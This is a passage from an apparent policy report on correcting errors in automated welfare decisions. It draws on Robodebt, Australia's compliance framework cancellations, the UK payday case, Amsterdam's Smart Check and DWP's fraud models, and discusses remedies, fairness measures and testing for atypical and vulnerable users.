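When an agency finds a fault, it needs to know who else the fault affected. Staff can work this out if each decision record includes the rule version and the data that the software used. They run the corrected rule on the old data and compare the results. Some people's results will stay the same, some will change, and some can't be recalculated because the old data lacks a fact that the corrected rule needs.

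Leah is in the third group, because the agency has only her annual income. Asking everyone like her for old payslips would repeat the original mistake. The agency should instead cancel every debt based only on the average, and raise a new debt only where it has evidence.

Finding every decision affected by an error can take years. Before December 2020, Services Australia, which pays Australian benefits, assessed some people's wages in the wrong fortnight, an error unrelated to Robodebt. According to The New Daily (2023), the agency paused its review of about 20,000 debts and identified about 87,000 other files that might contain the error. In December 2023, it and the Department of Social Services still could not tell the Ombudsman how many people they had underpaid or overpaid, or by how much. Austaxpolicy published the Ombudsman's advice to other agencies, which was to assess the scale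 of an error promptly and then consider every option for fixing past decisions. Parliament later chose an option less generous to claimants, making the old calculation lawful retrospectively and offering people with affected debts up to A$600 each.

A search should include closed cases and people who have left the benefit. Staff should also check a random sample of the cases it excluded. If they check 300 and find no errors, the error rate among the excluded cases is probably below 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number checked. With 60,000 excluded cases, up to 600 people could still be affected, so a larger sample may be worthwhile.

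Once the agency knows who is affected, it can correct their cases in bulk without waiting for them to claim. HMRC used a payroll check to restore thousands of Child Benefit payments. Compensation usually required a complaint, and only a few dozen people received it.

A rerun will also reveal overpayments. Automatically turning them into debts could create another Robodebt, so an official should review each one and consider whether the recipient could have known about the mistake.

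The agency must then correct the copies. A debt like Leah's may also be on file at the tax office and with a private debt collector, either of which could keep pursuing her after the benefits agency has cancelled it. Under Article 19 of the EU's GDPR, an organisation that corrects personal data must tell everyone it sent the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Australian privacy law generally requires this only if the person asks, and Leah may not know who has a copy. An agency can log every transfer, send corrections to the same recipients and ask them to confirm the change. Staff should recheck the record after the next routine data exchange, in case the recipient's system has sent the old figure back.

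### Reopening a final decision

An agency may know that a decision is wrong and still lack the power to change it. In common-law countries, an official who has made a final decision generally has no power to revisit it, a rule lawyers call *functus officio*. The rule is useful because without it an official who approved a pension could change their mind a month later.

Courts make an exception for some unlawful decisions and let the body that made them decide again. In *Minister for Immigration v Bhardwaj* (2002), an Australian tribunal had upheld the cancellation of a student's visa without hearing from him. The tribunal member did not know that the student had written to say he was ill and needed another date. After learning of the letter, the tribunal held a hearing and restored the visa. The High Court of Australia allowed this because the tribunal had not yet done what the law required.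 But officials cannot always tell which errors are serious enough for this exception, and an agency with 50,000 faulty decisions cannot take each one to court.

Statutes can provide a clearer power to correct decisions, though how much people get back depends on the details. Australian social security law lets the department review a decision whenever there is sufficient reason, even if nobody has asked, but a person who asks more than 13 weeks after receiving written notice is generally back-paid only to the date of the request. UK social security law allows officials to revise a decision at any time because of an "official error", but this excludes errors of law that only a later court ruling reveals. A successful test case can therefore change the rule without entitling other claimants to back payments.

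Germany's code for social benefits is more generous. An authority that wrongly refused a benefit must withdraw the refusal even after it has become final, and usually pays up to four years of arrears. If the authority wrongly approved a benefit, the law protects people who relied on the approval in good faith. This imbalance suits automated services because an agency needs to be able to correct thousands of decisions in people's favour at once, but should give individual attention to decisions that would leave them worse off.

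### The law changed and the software did not

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework tested many of these safeguards between 2022 and 2026. Under the framework, unemployed people must complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments, or risk losing their benefit. Private companies hired by the government set most of the tasks and record a demerit when someone misses one. After five demerits, a person enters the "Penalty Zone" if Services Australia judges them capable of the tasks. There, a first failure without a reasonable excuse costs a week's payment and a second costs two weeks'. A third ends the benefit, and the person has to reapply and gets nothing for at least four weeks.

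Until April 2022, the law said that an official who found no reasonable excuse "must" impose the penalty. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate, for example when someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (August 2025) found that the software had not changed. When an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse for a third failure, the system immediately cancelled the payment without anyone considering whether cancellation was appropriate.

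The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which runs the framework, had asked for the new wording. It thought the amendment would support its existing practice, so it planned no changes. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new word meant. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. DEWR replied that it did not expect any process to change, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

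Testing did not reveal the problem either, because DEWR tested its software against its own business rules, which it had not updated. An agency can prevent this by linking each rule in the code to the section of law behind it. When Parliament amends a section, the system owner gets a list of the affected rules, and any rule that can stop a payment stays off until a lawyer has approved it. Other Australian agencies may need to do the same. In its interim audits for 2025-26, the national auditor, the ANAO, found significant breaches of legislation in the delivery of programs and payments at three of them, including Services Australia.

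Outside lawyers advising DEWR on another matter noticed the error in September 2023. DEWR received draft advice in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July, almost ten months after the first warning. By then, 985 unlawful cancellations had affected 964 people. If they were spread evenly over the 27 months, roughly 350 came after the warning. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September, but found that it should have acted soon after the draft advice arrived. The Ombudsman wrote that by continuing the cancellations, DEWR appeared to have passed the risk to job seekers. The government would have lost very little by pausing temporarily, since it could have imposed any lawful penalties later.

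### What people got back

DEWR first wrote to the people affected in June 2025, about 11 months after the last of these cancellations and more than three years after the first. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that 604 people had received A$872,963.80 by 1 December 2025, or about A$1,445 each, close to four weeks of benefit at 2025 rates. On average, then, the payments covered the missing benefit and little or nothing for the consequences of losing it. Anyone who had borrowed to pay the rent had to claim for that separately.

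DEWR could not rerun these cases, because software cannot show what an official would have decided after considering them. It tried to work this out from the files and offered compensation only to people it believed would have kept their payment. It recommended payment for 651 people. The other 313 could send more information, but only 54 had done so. DEWR's first letter did not give the date of the cancellation.

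The Ombudsman found this approach unfair because it made people search for evidence of their circumstances three years earlier to fix an error that was not theirs. DEWR said the compensation scheme requires it to consider each person's actual loss. All 313 people had lost their payment under an unlawful process, though some might also have lost it under a lawful one. Paying them the same average amount would have cost about A$450,000, which seems a reasonable price for sparing them the search and DEWR the second round of reviews.

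The people affected were poorly placed to fight a claim. First Nations people made up 46% of them, compared with 16% of people using the employment service. About a quarter of all those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as homelessness or a mental illness.

The second report also examined what happens before a cancellation. In the Penalty Zone, the system suspends a person's payment as soon as the company records a failure, while people with fewer demerits get five business days to explain first. Services Australia investigated 18,170 of these recorded failures and rejected 27% of them after talking to the person. The most common reasons were a medical condition and confusion about the requirement, such as turning up on the wrong day. A phone call before the suspension could have revealed either problem. The Ombudsman recommended giving everyone the five days, and DEWR's *Secretary's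 statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025) accepted the recommendations that applied to the department.

### Compensation that people have to claim

Australia's main remedy for losses like these is the scheme for Compensation for Detriment caused by Defective Administration, which lets an agency pay for harm caused by its own poor administration. The Department of Finance's *Act of grace payments, waiver of debts to the Commonwealth* describes two others, discretionary "act of grace" payments and debt waivers, as last resorts. The main scheme does not cover contractors' actions, according to the Department of Finance's *Scheme for Compensation for Detriment caused by Defective Administration (RMG 409)*. A job seeker might therefore have to use two schemes if they lost money partly because a contractor wrongly recorded a demerit and partly because the software skipped a step.

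In March 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Government agencies unfair and unreasonable in administering financial remedies* (2026) reported on how four agencies handled these remedies: Services Australia, Home Affairs, Foreign Affairs and Trade, and the Department of Finance itself. The Ombudsman found that their handling was sometimes "defensive, passive, secretive, inconsistent and untimely". The agencies had failed to correct large-scale errors on their own initiative and had not provided an easy way to claim. DEWR was not one of the four, but the Ombudsman thought the same problems were almost certainly more widespread.

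The 964 people may be a small part of the total. In September 2024, DEWR paused a second kind of cancellation, for people who had not met a "reconnection requirement", such as attending a new appointment, within four weeks. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, put the number of these cancellations at more than 80,000 in one year before the pause. Nobody has established how many were unlawful. In August 2026, DEWR was still identifying people who might have lost money through incorrect cancellations, and planned to invite them to claim compensation once it had finished. On 19 October, it announced that cancellations for unmet reconnection requirements would resume a week later.

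Handling claims individually could be slow at that scale. If half of one year's 80,000 cancellations were wrong and each claim took an official two hours, processing them would take about 47 full-time staff a year. The government has set aside A$44 million for the framework, and The Point (2026) reported that most of it would go towards human decision-makers. DEWR could save much of the officials' time by automatically repaying the lost benefit where its records show that a cancellation was unlawful, and requiring claims only for further losses. The Ombudsman's first report suggested planning for large-scale remedies of this kind.

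### Suspending first or asking first

HMRC now asks families for evidence before it suspends their Child Benefit, and the results of its first rollout give a rough estimate of the cost. About 38% of the cases were ineligible and 59% were eligible. If HMRC waits a month for a reply, it pays each ineligible family with one child £27.05 a week for an extra 4.33 weeks, or £117. If it never recovers that money, asking first costs an average of 0.38 × £117, or about £45 per case.

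Suspending first avoids that cost but harms the eligible families. If H is the average harm to each of them, the average harm per case is 0.59 × H. The two approaches break even when H is £45 ÷ 0.59, or about £75, so suspending first is better only if H is lower.

H covers things like overdraft fees, late rent, borrowing and worry. It excludes the suspended benefit, because HMRC backdates it, and the time spent replying, because families have to reply either way. Many well-off families would hardly notice a missing month, but if one eligible family in five suffers £400 of harm and the rest none, the average is £80, which is already too high. Suspensions can also hurt people outside the dispute. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Submission Inquiry into the integrity of the National Disability Insurance Scheme* describes care providers under financial strain while the agency held back payments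 to check their claims, although it was unclear how often disabled people lost services as a result.

The answer changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Cost of asking first, per case | Suspending first is better if average harm is below |
|---|---|---|
| First rollout, nothing recovered | £45 | £75 |
| HMRC recovers half the extra payments | £22 | £38 |
| Asking takes two months | £89 | £151 |
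| Payroll check comes first (49% ineligible, 48% eligible) | £57 | £120 |
| Northern Ireland results (10% ineligible, 90% eligible) | £12 | £13 |
| Very strong evidence (95% ineligible, 5% eligible) | £111 | £2,227 |
| Suspending first makes one more family per 200 cases report a move | £76 | £129 |

Asking first costs less if the agency can recover the money later, but it may struggle to collect from someone who has left the country, and a debt of £117 may not be worth pursuing abroad. HMRC would probably recover much less than half. Recovery would be easier for a benefit whose recipients usually stay in the country, although taking money back from poor people also harms them.

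The last row tests deterrence. HMRC's estimated saving is roughly £6,300 per ineligible claim, so if one more family reported a move for every 200 cases, the value of suspending first would rise by about £32 per case. The effect would probably be smaller, because a family that has moved abroad loses the benefit either way. Under suspension first, it loses only one extra month's payment, which is unlikely to deter someone hoping to collect for years. The chance of getting caught probably matters much more, and it is the same under both approaches.

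Asking first would have cost about £1.1 million across the 23,794 cases, less than 2% of the £60 million that HMRC estimates it saved. About 14,000 eligible families would have had a month to reply before losing any money. The strength of the evidence makes the biggest difference in the table. An agency that can show from past cases that 95% of the people it flags are ineligible has a good argument for suspending a small supplement before asking. If the benefit pays the rent, wrongly flagging even 5% may be too many, because a family could lose its home before the agency reads its reply.

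## Serving people whose circumstances are unusual

A month to reply helps a family only if the agency will accept the evidence they have and someone in the household can read the letter. These are separate problems. Atypical users, such as Leah, have circumstances the software was not designed for, so it is more likely to be wrong about them. Vulnerable users are those who would suffer more than most people from a mistake or a difficult process, or who would find it harder to get a mistake corrected.

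A well-paid consultant with income from three countries is atypical but can hire an accountant. A widower who struggles to read may have a simple pension that the software always calculates correctly, but he has trouble when he has to answer a letter. Many people are both atypical and vulnerable, often for the same reason.

| Circumstance | Why the software may be wrong | Why the person may struggle |
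|---|---|---|
| Irregular pay | The rule assumes a steady wage | No savings to cover a bad month |
| Missing or mismatched records | Two databases spell a name differently | Has to prove a fact the agency should already know |
| A rare illness | Few past cases resemble this one | May be too ill to collect medical evidence |
| A life on both sides of a border | Each country holds half the record, as with Northern Ireland residents who flew home through Dublin | Has to deal with two agencies |
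| Disability | The form does not ask about what matters | May be unable to use the form |
| Low literacy | An answer is missing or in the wrong box | Cannot follow the letter |
| A crisis, such as leaving a violent partner | Address and household have just changed | Has left the documents behind |

Atypical and vulnerable users need different help. Atypical users need a rule that fits them, or an official who can set the rule aside. Leah's averaged income would still have been wrong if a patient adviser had helped her. Vulnerable users, like the widower, need time, assistance and some protection from the consequences of a mistake, which a better formula would not provide.

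### The work of claiming

Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, who study public administration, call the effort that a service demands "administrative burden". Their 2018 book of that name divides it into learning costs (such as finding out that a benefit exists), compliance costs (such as filling in forms and collecting documents) and psychological costs (such as stress and shame). A parent who opened HMRC's 73-question letter faced all three at once.

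Some economists have defended a certain amount of burden, arguing that it deters the people who need a benefit least. But when US Social Security offices closed, the people who stopped applying tended to have little education and low past earnings. In an experiment published in 2019, Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo studied about 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food benefits but did not receive them. Over nine months, 6% of those left alone enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got a letter about the benefit and 18% of those who also got help with the application. The letters and help brought in people who were somewhat less needy than those who enrolled anyway, which is consistent with the economists' argument.

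So whether burden keeps out the poorest people depends on the obstacle, and the neediest may not respond even when offered help. The experiment gives clearer evidence that practical help works, since it roughly doubled the effect of information alone.

Everyone in Australia who wants government-funded aged care must go through My Aged Care, which has a website and a contact centre. The Office of the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Review of My Aged Care* (2025) found it too complex, especially for people from diverse backgrounds, those in remote areas and those with complex needs or limited digital skills. The Inspector-General argued that it is not enough for the service to work for most people, because anyone who cannot get through it has no other way to reach care.

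### What an average hides

Suppose software makes the wrong decision for 1% of a service's 99,000 ordinary users and for 30% of its 1,000 users with unusual circumstances. That is 990 + 300 = 1,290 errors among 100,000 people, or 1.29%, so the agency can truthfully say that the software is right almost 99% of the time. A manager who wants to improve that figure has an incentive to neglect the unusual users, because halving the error rate for ordinary users would cut the overall rate to 0.8%, while eliminating every error among the unusual users would cut it only to 0.99%.

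Random testing can miss errors that affect a small group. A random sample of 10,000 cases will contain about 50 from a group that makes up 0.5% of users. If testers find no errors among those 50, the group's error rate could still plausibly be as high as 6% (3 ÷ 50, by the rule of three). Software with that error rate would pass the test almost one time in 20.

To show that the error rate is probably below 1%, testers need about 300 cases from the group without a single error. A random sample would need 60,000 cases to include that many. If one of the 300 is wrong, testers can show only that the rate is probably below about 1.6%, and they would need about 470 cases with only that one error to show that it is probably below 1%. Picking cases directly from the group takes much less work, but the agency first has to know that the group exists.

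### Two paydays in one month

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) overlooked perhaps 85,000 people whose circumstances were unusual only in the date they were paid. They claimed Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, in or out of work. Software recalculates the benefit every month from the wages that employers report. Each claimant's monthly assessment period starts on the same day of the month as their first claim.

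Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, claimed on 31 August 2017, so her periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next. The school paid her £472 on the last working day of each month. When the month ended on a weekend, her wages arrived a day or two early and fell into the same period as the previous month's, usually leaving the next period with none.

Parents can earn a set amount, the work allowance, before their wages reduce the benefit. Johnson's was £192 a month, and each pound above it cut her benefit by 63p. Over two periods, the calculation looks like this.

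| | First period | Second period | Total cut in benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wage in each period | 63% of (£472 − £192) = £176 | £176 | £353 |
| Both wages in the first | 63% of (£944 − £192) = £474 | £0 | £474 |

She earned the same amount either way but lost £121, because a month's allowance goes unused in a period without wages. In 2018, someone with Johnson's dates had four such periods and lost about £484.

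The payments also varied widely. Claire Woods, who worked for a county council, received £64 after one period and well over £1,000 after several others. Erin Barrett, a hospital healthcare assistant, fell about £1,800 behind with her rent, turned to food banks and twice attempted suicide. Neither had been in unusual difficulty before, so it was an atypical payday that made them vulnerable.

They could not solve the problem themselves. Barrett asked her employer for a different payday, but the employer refused. Woods closed her claim and opened a new one, but the rules gave her the same dates. She turned down a promotion and later left her planned career to work for a local auction house that would pay her in the first week of the month.

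Johnson, Woods, Barrett and a fourth mother, Katie Stewart, took the department to court. In 2019 they won on the argument that the regulations already let officials assign a wage to the month it was for. At the Court of Appeal, in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), Lady Justice Rose rejected that reading "with some reluctance". The same regulation had to cover bonuses, casual work and lump sums, and she accepted that an automated benefit could not work if someone had to judge which month each payment belonged to. The women still won, because Rose held that refusing to make an exception for this one predictable pattern was irrational, which is very hard to prove against a government.

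The department had argued that a fix would be too expensive. One witness put the minimum cost of a new calculator at many hundreds of millions of pounds, and another put it at £7.35 million. The alternative was for an official to spend about an hour and a half on each affected claim, and to repeat the work if the claimant changed jobs. For 85,000 people that is 127,500 hours, or about £3.2 million at £25 an hour. Three rounds of this work would cost more than the lower estimate for the calculator.

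Rose did not believe that the software was so rigid. Anyone can look up which months will end on a weekend, and the department had already amended the rules many times for other reasons. In January 2012 officials had told a minister that they were working on thresholds to prompt a check when someone's earnings changed sharply, but they later dropped the idea.

The court left the department to choose a remedy. Regulations of October 2020 let the department move a reported wage into a different assessment period, according to a ministerial answer published by Parallel Parliament. Lord Justice Underhill stressed that the ruling depended on the particular circumstances of the case. People with truly irregular earnings gained nothing from it and can still lose the benefit of an allowance in a month when they receive no earnings.

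No single formula suits irregular pay. Robodebt averaged people's earnings, although the law required the actual figures. Universal Credit used actual earnings, but a small adjustment would have been fairer. For Carer's Allowance, officials followed faulty guidance on averaging fluctuating earnings from April 2015 to September 2025. The government announced that it would review over 200,000 cases (Parallel Parliament, *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*, 2026). It expects that around 25,000 carers may have debts reduced, cancelled or refunded.

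### Looking for hard cases before launch

A simple test would have revealed the payday problem before anyone claimed. Testers invent a claimant with a steady monthly wage, move one payday a day earlier, and check that the total benefit for the year stays the same. The claimant's circumstances haven't changed, so any difference points to a fault. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and its advantage is that nobody has to work out the correct amount first. A program could try all 961 combinations of 31 paydays and 31 claim dates in a few minutes.

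Someone still has to think of moving the payday. Front-line staff are the best people to ask, because they know which cases they already handle outside the system. Advisers and payroll staff would have been useful too. In Johnson's case, a payroll specialist told the court that the last working day of the month was by far the most common payday among monthly payrolls. Each exception these people list becomes a constructed case, and experienced officials should agree on the right answer before they see the software's.

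Constructed cases show that an error can happen but not how often it does. To estimate how often, testers can oversample by deliberately choosing more real cases from small groups than a random sample would contain. Suppose unusual cases are 1% of the real workload. Testers check 300 unusual cases and 700 ordinary ones, and find the software wrong in 90 of the first and 7 of the second. The raw error rate of 9.7% overstates the overall rate because unusual cases make up 30% of the sample. Weighting the two groups by their true shares of the workload gives an overall rate of 1.29%, and the testers also learn that the software is wrong in about 30% of unusual cases.

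Old files leave out everyone who gave up before the agency opened a file. Only trials with real people can show where that happens. In Wallace, the disability organisations asked agencies to design automated systems with the people those systems will affect. An agency could pay disabled people, people with low literacy and their advocates to attempt realistic tasks, such as reporting a new address or challenging a refusal, and watch where they get stuck. A problem that affects one person in ten has a 41% chance of turning up in a trial with five participants and an 88% chance in a trial with 20.

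Testers should also read the list of facts that a model uses. The city of Rotterdam dropped a welfare fraud model after journalists showed that it singled out migrant mothers in poor areas. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city could have spotted this before launch by examining the model's categories in light of the history of the Dutch welfare system. This kind of review takes a few days and can show which groups the statistical tests should focus on, but it cannot replace those tests, as Amsterdam found when it tried to build a fairer model.

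### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants and find more mistakes among those it did investigate. Its model, Smart Check, scored each application on 15 facts and flagged those scoring above 0.56 for a closer look. *Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms, lists data on housing, assets, income and earlier benefits. One enforcement officer would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate, and an official from another department would decide. Investigators could demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so even applicants who had done nothing wrong had reason to fear being flagged.

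The designers left out gender and nationality and chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect. They knew that other facts might still be proxies for them, so they tested for bias. The city also shared its code and results with journalists, who describe them in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| Question | Name of measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
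|---|---|---|---|
| What share of the group did the model flag? | Statistical parity | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| What share of the flags were wrong? | False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| What share of the whole group did it wrongly flag? | False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| What share of people with sound applications did it flag? | False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the second measure and harder on non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The measures conflict because officials thought about 60% of applications from non-Dutch applicants were worth investigating, compared with 47% of those from Dutch applicants. If a new model flagged 30% of sound applications and 70% of faulty ones in both groups, it would flag 120 sound and 420 faulty applications among 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, so 22% of the flags would be wrong. Among 1,000 Dutch applicants,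 it would flag 159 sound and 329 faulty applications, so 33% would be wrong. When the share of faulty applications differs between groups like this, no model that ever flags sound applications can give equal results on all four measures.

An agency therefore has to make a moral choice about which measure of fairness to use. Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted the burden of needless investigations to fall equally on every group. The first model was biased by that measure. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. The city's caseworkers were also biased, but in different ways. For example, they wrongly investigated women more often than men.

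Some of the bias may have come from the training data, which recorded whom officials had investigated and what they had concluded. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that made the same mistake in the 1980s. Its program learned from past admissions decisions and kept rejecting women and people from immigrant backgrounds, as the staff had done.

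Amsterdam tried to correct for this by reweighting the training data. It made the cases of Western applicants count for more if they had deserved investigation, and those of non-Western applicants count for more if they had not. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, but full-time parents fared worse than before.

The city then tried the model on live applications for about three months in mid-2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with wrong flags more common for Dutch applicants than for others, and 22% more common for women than for men. The model led to more investigations than before and was barely better at finding applications worth investigating. The city shelved it in November 2023.

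The failure was partly due to a threshold that was far too low, which the city could have raised. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applications. If 7% is close to the true share that deserve investigation, a score that meant a 56% chance of a problem in the training data would mean only about a 9% chance among ordinary applications. Nobody has fully explained why the bias reversed.

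Amsterdam deserves credit for testing on real applications and for stopping. The UK Cabinet Office's *Test, Learn and Grow Playbook* (2026) tells officials to use test results to decide whether to continue, change, pause or stop, but agencies seldom stop after years of work. However, Amsterdam had gone ahead with the project even though a council of welfare recipients it consulted sharply criticised it, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The city's register entry, last updated in September 2025, lists the model as "out of use" but still includes the claim that it picks out applications better than staff do.

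### The UK's fairness tests

DWP uses machine learning to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment. The model refers risky requests to an official, who does not see the score or know that the model chose the case. This is a good safeguard against automation bias. The official approves or refuses each request, and approved requests are typically delayed by one day.

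DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares how often the model referred different groups in 2024-25, and how often officials then refused the request. A figure of 2 in the table means twice as likely as the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
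| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

People in the oldest group are clearly atypical users. Most people over 66 claim a pension instead, and the few on Universal Credit qualify through a younger partner or because they moved from an older benefit. DWP advised caution about the result because they made up 0.1% of the data, but the difference was statistically significant. The department had also known about a possible problem for some time. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reported that DWP was already running weekly checks because of some evidence of bias towards older claimants.

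DWP concluded that there was minimal concern of unfair treatment and decided to retrain the model. Its method was lenient because it counted a result as good whenever a group's referral rate and its rate of correct referrals were both higher or both lower than the comparison group's. Couples passed because both of their rates were lower than those of single people, even though the model referred them almost as often and those referrals were only about a quarter as likely to be correct.

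Whether the model was biased against non-UK nationals depends on the measure. Officials confirmed their referrals about as often as those of UK nationals, which suggests that a referral meant the same thing for both groups. But the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, so they were also at least 2.27 times as likely to be wrongly referred, which Amsterdam would have counted as bias.

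In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed an inquiry into the model. The IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that classified information from DWP satisfied the authority that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. This reassurance is weaker than it sounds, because Smart Check did not use nationality either.

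The model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that officials refused, according to a letter from DWP to MPs. The department credits its other controls with most of the fall in this type of fraud. A saving this small can justify a one-day delay, but not much more.

DWP is now testing AI on a more intrusive check. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that a model was helping to choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which officials re-examine whether someone is getting the right amount. The department said staff would make all the decisions. A month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims such models had referred for investigation, and with what results for different groups. The department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use machine learning "to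 refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This may be accurate, because a case review is not formally a fraud investigation, but the department gave the MP no figures.

There is little independent evidence on the reviews themselves. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) carried out the first empirical study, *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, which included interviews with 22 claimants. They expect millions of people to go through a review in the coming years. In December, Disability News Service reported in *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) on a woman whose claim the department kept reviewing although it knew she had a history of suicidal thoughts. Those reviews may have had nothing to do with the new model, but a model that ranks claims only by the chance of an error would not take into account how another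 review might affect her.

A fair trial would measure both. DWP could review a random sample of claims as well as those the model chooses, and publish for each group how many claims were correct, how long the reviews took and how many people stopped replying. If a review is likely to cause serious harm, officials should be able to skip it, postpone it, or check records without involving the claimant. Before seeing any results, the department should decide which ones would end the trial.

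### Referring uncertain cases to people

Once a service is running, software can decide the cases it handles well and refer the rest to officials. Suppose 90 of every 100 cases are clear and 10 are unclear, and the software gets 1% of the clear cases and 15% of the unclear ones wrong. If it decides them all, it makes 0.9 + 1.5 = 2.4 errors per 100 cases. If officials decide the unclear cases and get 5% of them wrong, the total falls to 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. If the officials are also wrong 15% of the time, referral only adds a delay.

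After unclear cases are referred to officials, most of the remaining errors are in the clear cases, which no official sees. If 9,000 out of 10,000 cases are clear and the software gets 1% of those wrong, it makes 90 errors. These may be scattered among unrelated people, but they could also all fall within a group of 100 people who share the same unusual circumstance. The software would then be wrong about 90% of that group, while its error rate for clear cases still looked low at 1%.

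The software's confidence would have been as poor a guide in Johnson's case as in Leah's. Johnson's employer reported her wages accurately and on time, and the program added them up correctly, so no score based on the quality of that data would have sent her case to an official.

A large drop in her payment would have been a better reason for referral. If Universal Credit had referred every claim where the award fell by half while the person's job stayed the same, officials would have seen the payday pattern within months. Wallace suggests annual audits of past cases to work out how complex a case must be before a human takes over. The audits would also identify groups whose cases the software gets wrong without flagging them as uncertain.

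### Exceptions, help and first contact

An official who receives an unusual case needs the power to depart from the rule. The 2020 regulations on Universal Credit are a good model because they give officials one specific power, to move a wage to another period, and leave the rest of the calculation to the software. A broader power would help more people but would bring back the uneven decisions that automation was supposed to prevent.

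Many unusual claims fail for lack of proof. An agency can accept other kinds of evidence, such as a letter from a refuge in place of a tenancy agreement, or collect the evidence itself. For example, an official can spend ten minutes calling a former manager who will not speak to the claimant. If another public body holds the only missing document, the agency should have to request it. Staff also need permission to decide on incomplete evidence when a person has a good reason for not having more, or the standard of proof will remain hardest to meet for people with the most chaotic lives.

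The agency can sometimes contact people before anything goes wrong. DWP could have worked out from the calendar and payroll data, months ahead, which claimants would receive two wages in one period. It could then have corrected the payment or at least warned them not to spend the larger one. Similarly, someone with motor neurone disease may decline faster than a standard care assessment allows for, so an official could arrange the next assessment without waiting for a request.

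Unexpected contact from a benefits agency can also frighten people. If the person's money is safe, the agency should say so in its first message. A single official should handle the case so that the person does not have to explain a bereavement or an illness to someone new each time.

### Recording vulnerability without exposing it

An agency must record something about people to adapt to their circumstances or test whether it treats a group fairly. People have good reasons to object to this. A note about mental illness may stay on file for years after it stops being true, more staff may read it than need to, and a later model could treat it as a sign of risk.

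An agency usually doesn't need to know a person's diagnosis to help with their case. Staff can follow a note such as "phone before writing" or "do not stop payments without speaking to her sister" without knowing the reason for it. The person should agree to the note, be able to see and change it, and know who else can read it. The software must also act on the note. If it posts an automatic suspension letter despite a note to phone first, the person has shared private information for no benefit.

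Fairness tests need facts such as ethnicity or disability, but not names. DWP asks Universal Credit claimants optional equality questions, and uses the answers only if at least 70% of the relevant group responds. Too few of the people its model referred had answered, so age was the only characteristic protected by equality law that it could test. The rule is sensible because people who skip the questions may differ from those who answer, but it leaves the department with the least information about the claimants who trust it least. The department could instead have an independent body survey a random sample of the people the model referred and work hard to get replies. If nearly everyone in the sample answered, a few hundred responses would be more reliable than thousands from people who chose to respond.

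Amsterdam let outsiders check its results without seeing anyone's file. Lighthouse Reports designed the tests, the city ran them on its own computers, and the journalists received only totals for each group. They had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. An auditor with legal access to the data would be better. Totals can also identify people when a group is very small, so an agency may have to combine several years of results before publishing them.

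Even perfect equality data would not have revealed the payday problem. Equality law protects a fixed list of characteristics, and Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that software can disadvantage groups not on it. The four mothers had also argued that the benefit discriminated against people with monthly wages and a variable payday. The government replied that the law does not recognise this as a status, and the court did not need to decide the point. An agency that tests only for age, sex, race and disability would have missed the mothers, even though its payroll data already included the one fact it needed, the date they were paid, which was not private.

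## Checking that the safeguards work

Universal Credit's payment records showed four mothers' benefit jumping up and down from month to month, but the payday fault that caused this lasted until they took the government to court. Testing before launch will always miss some faults, so an agency also has to measure the service while it runs. A short set of measures is enough, provided managers know how each one can mislead them.

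| Measure | Formula | Source | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Wrong decisions ÷ decisions checked | Random audit | An auditor who sees only the agency's file may repeat its mistake |
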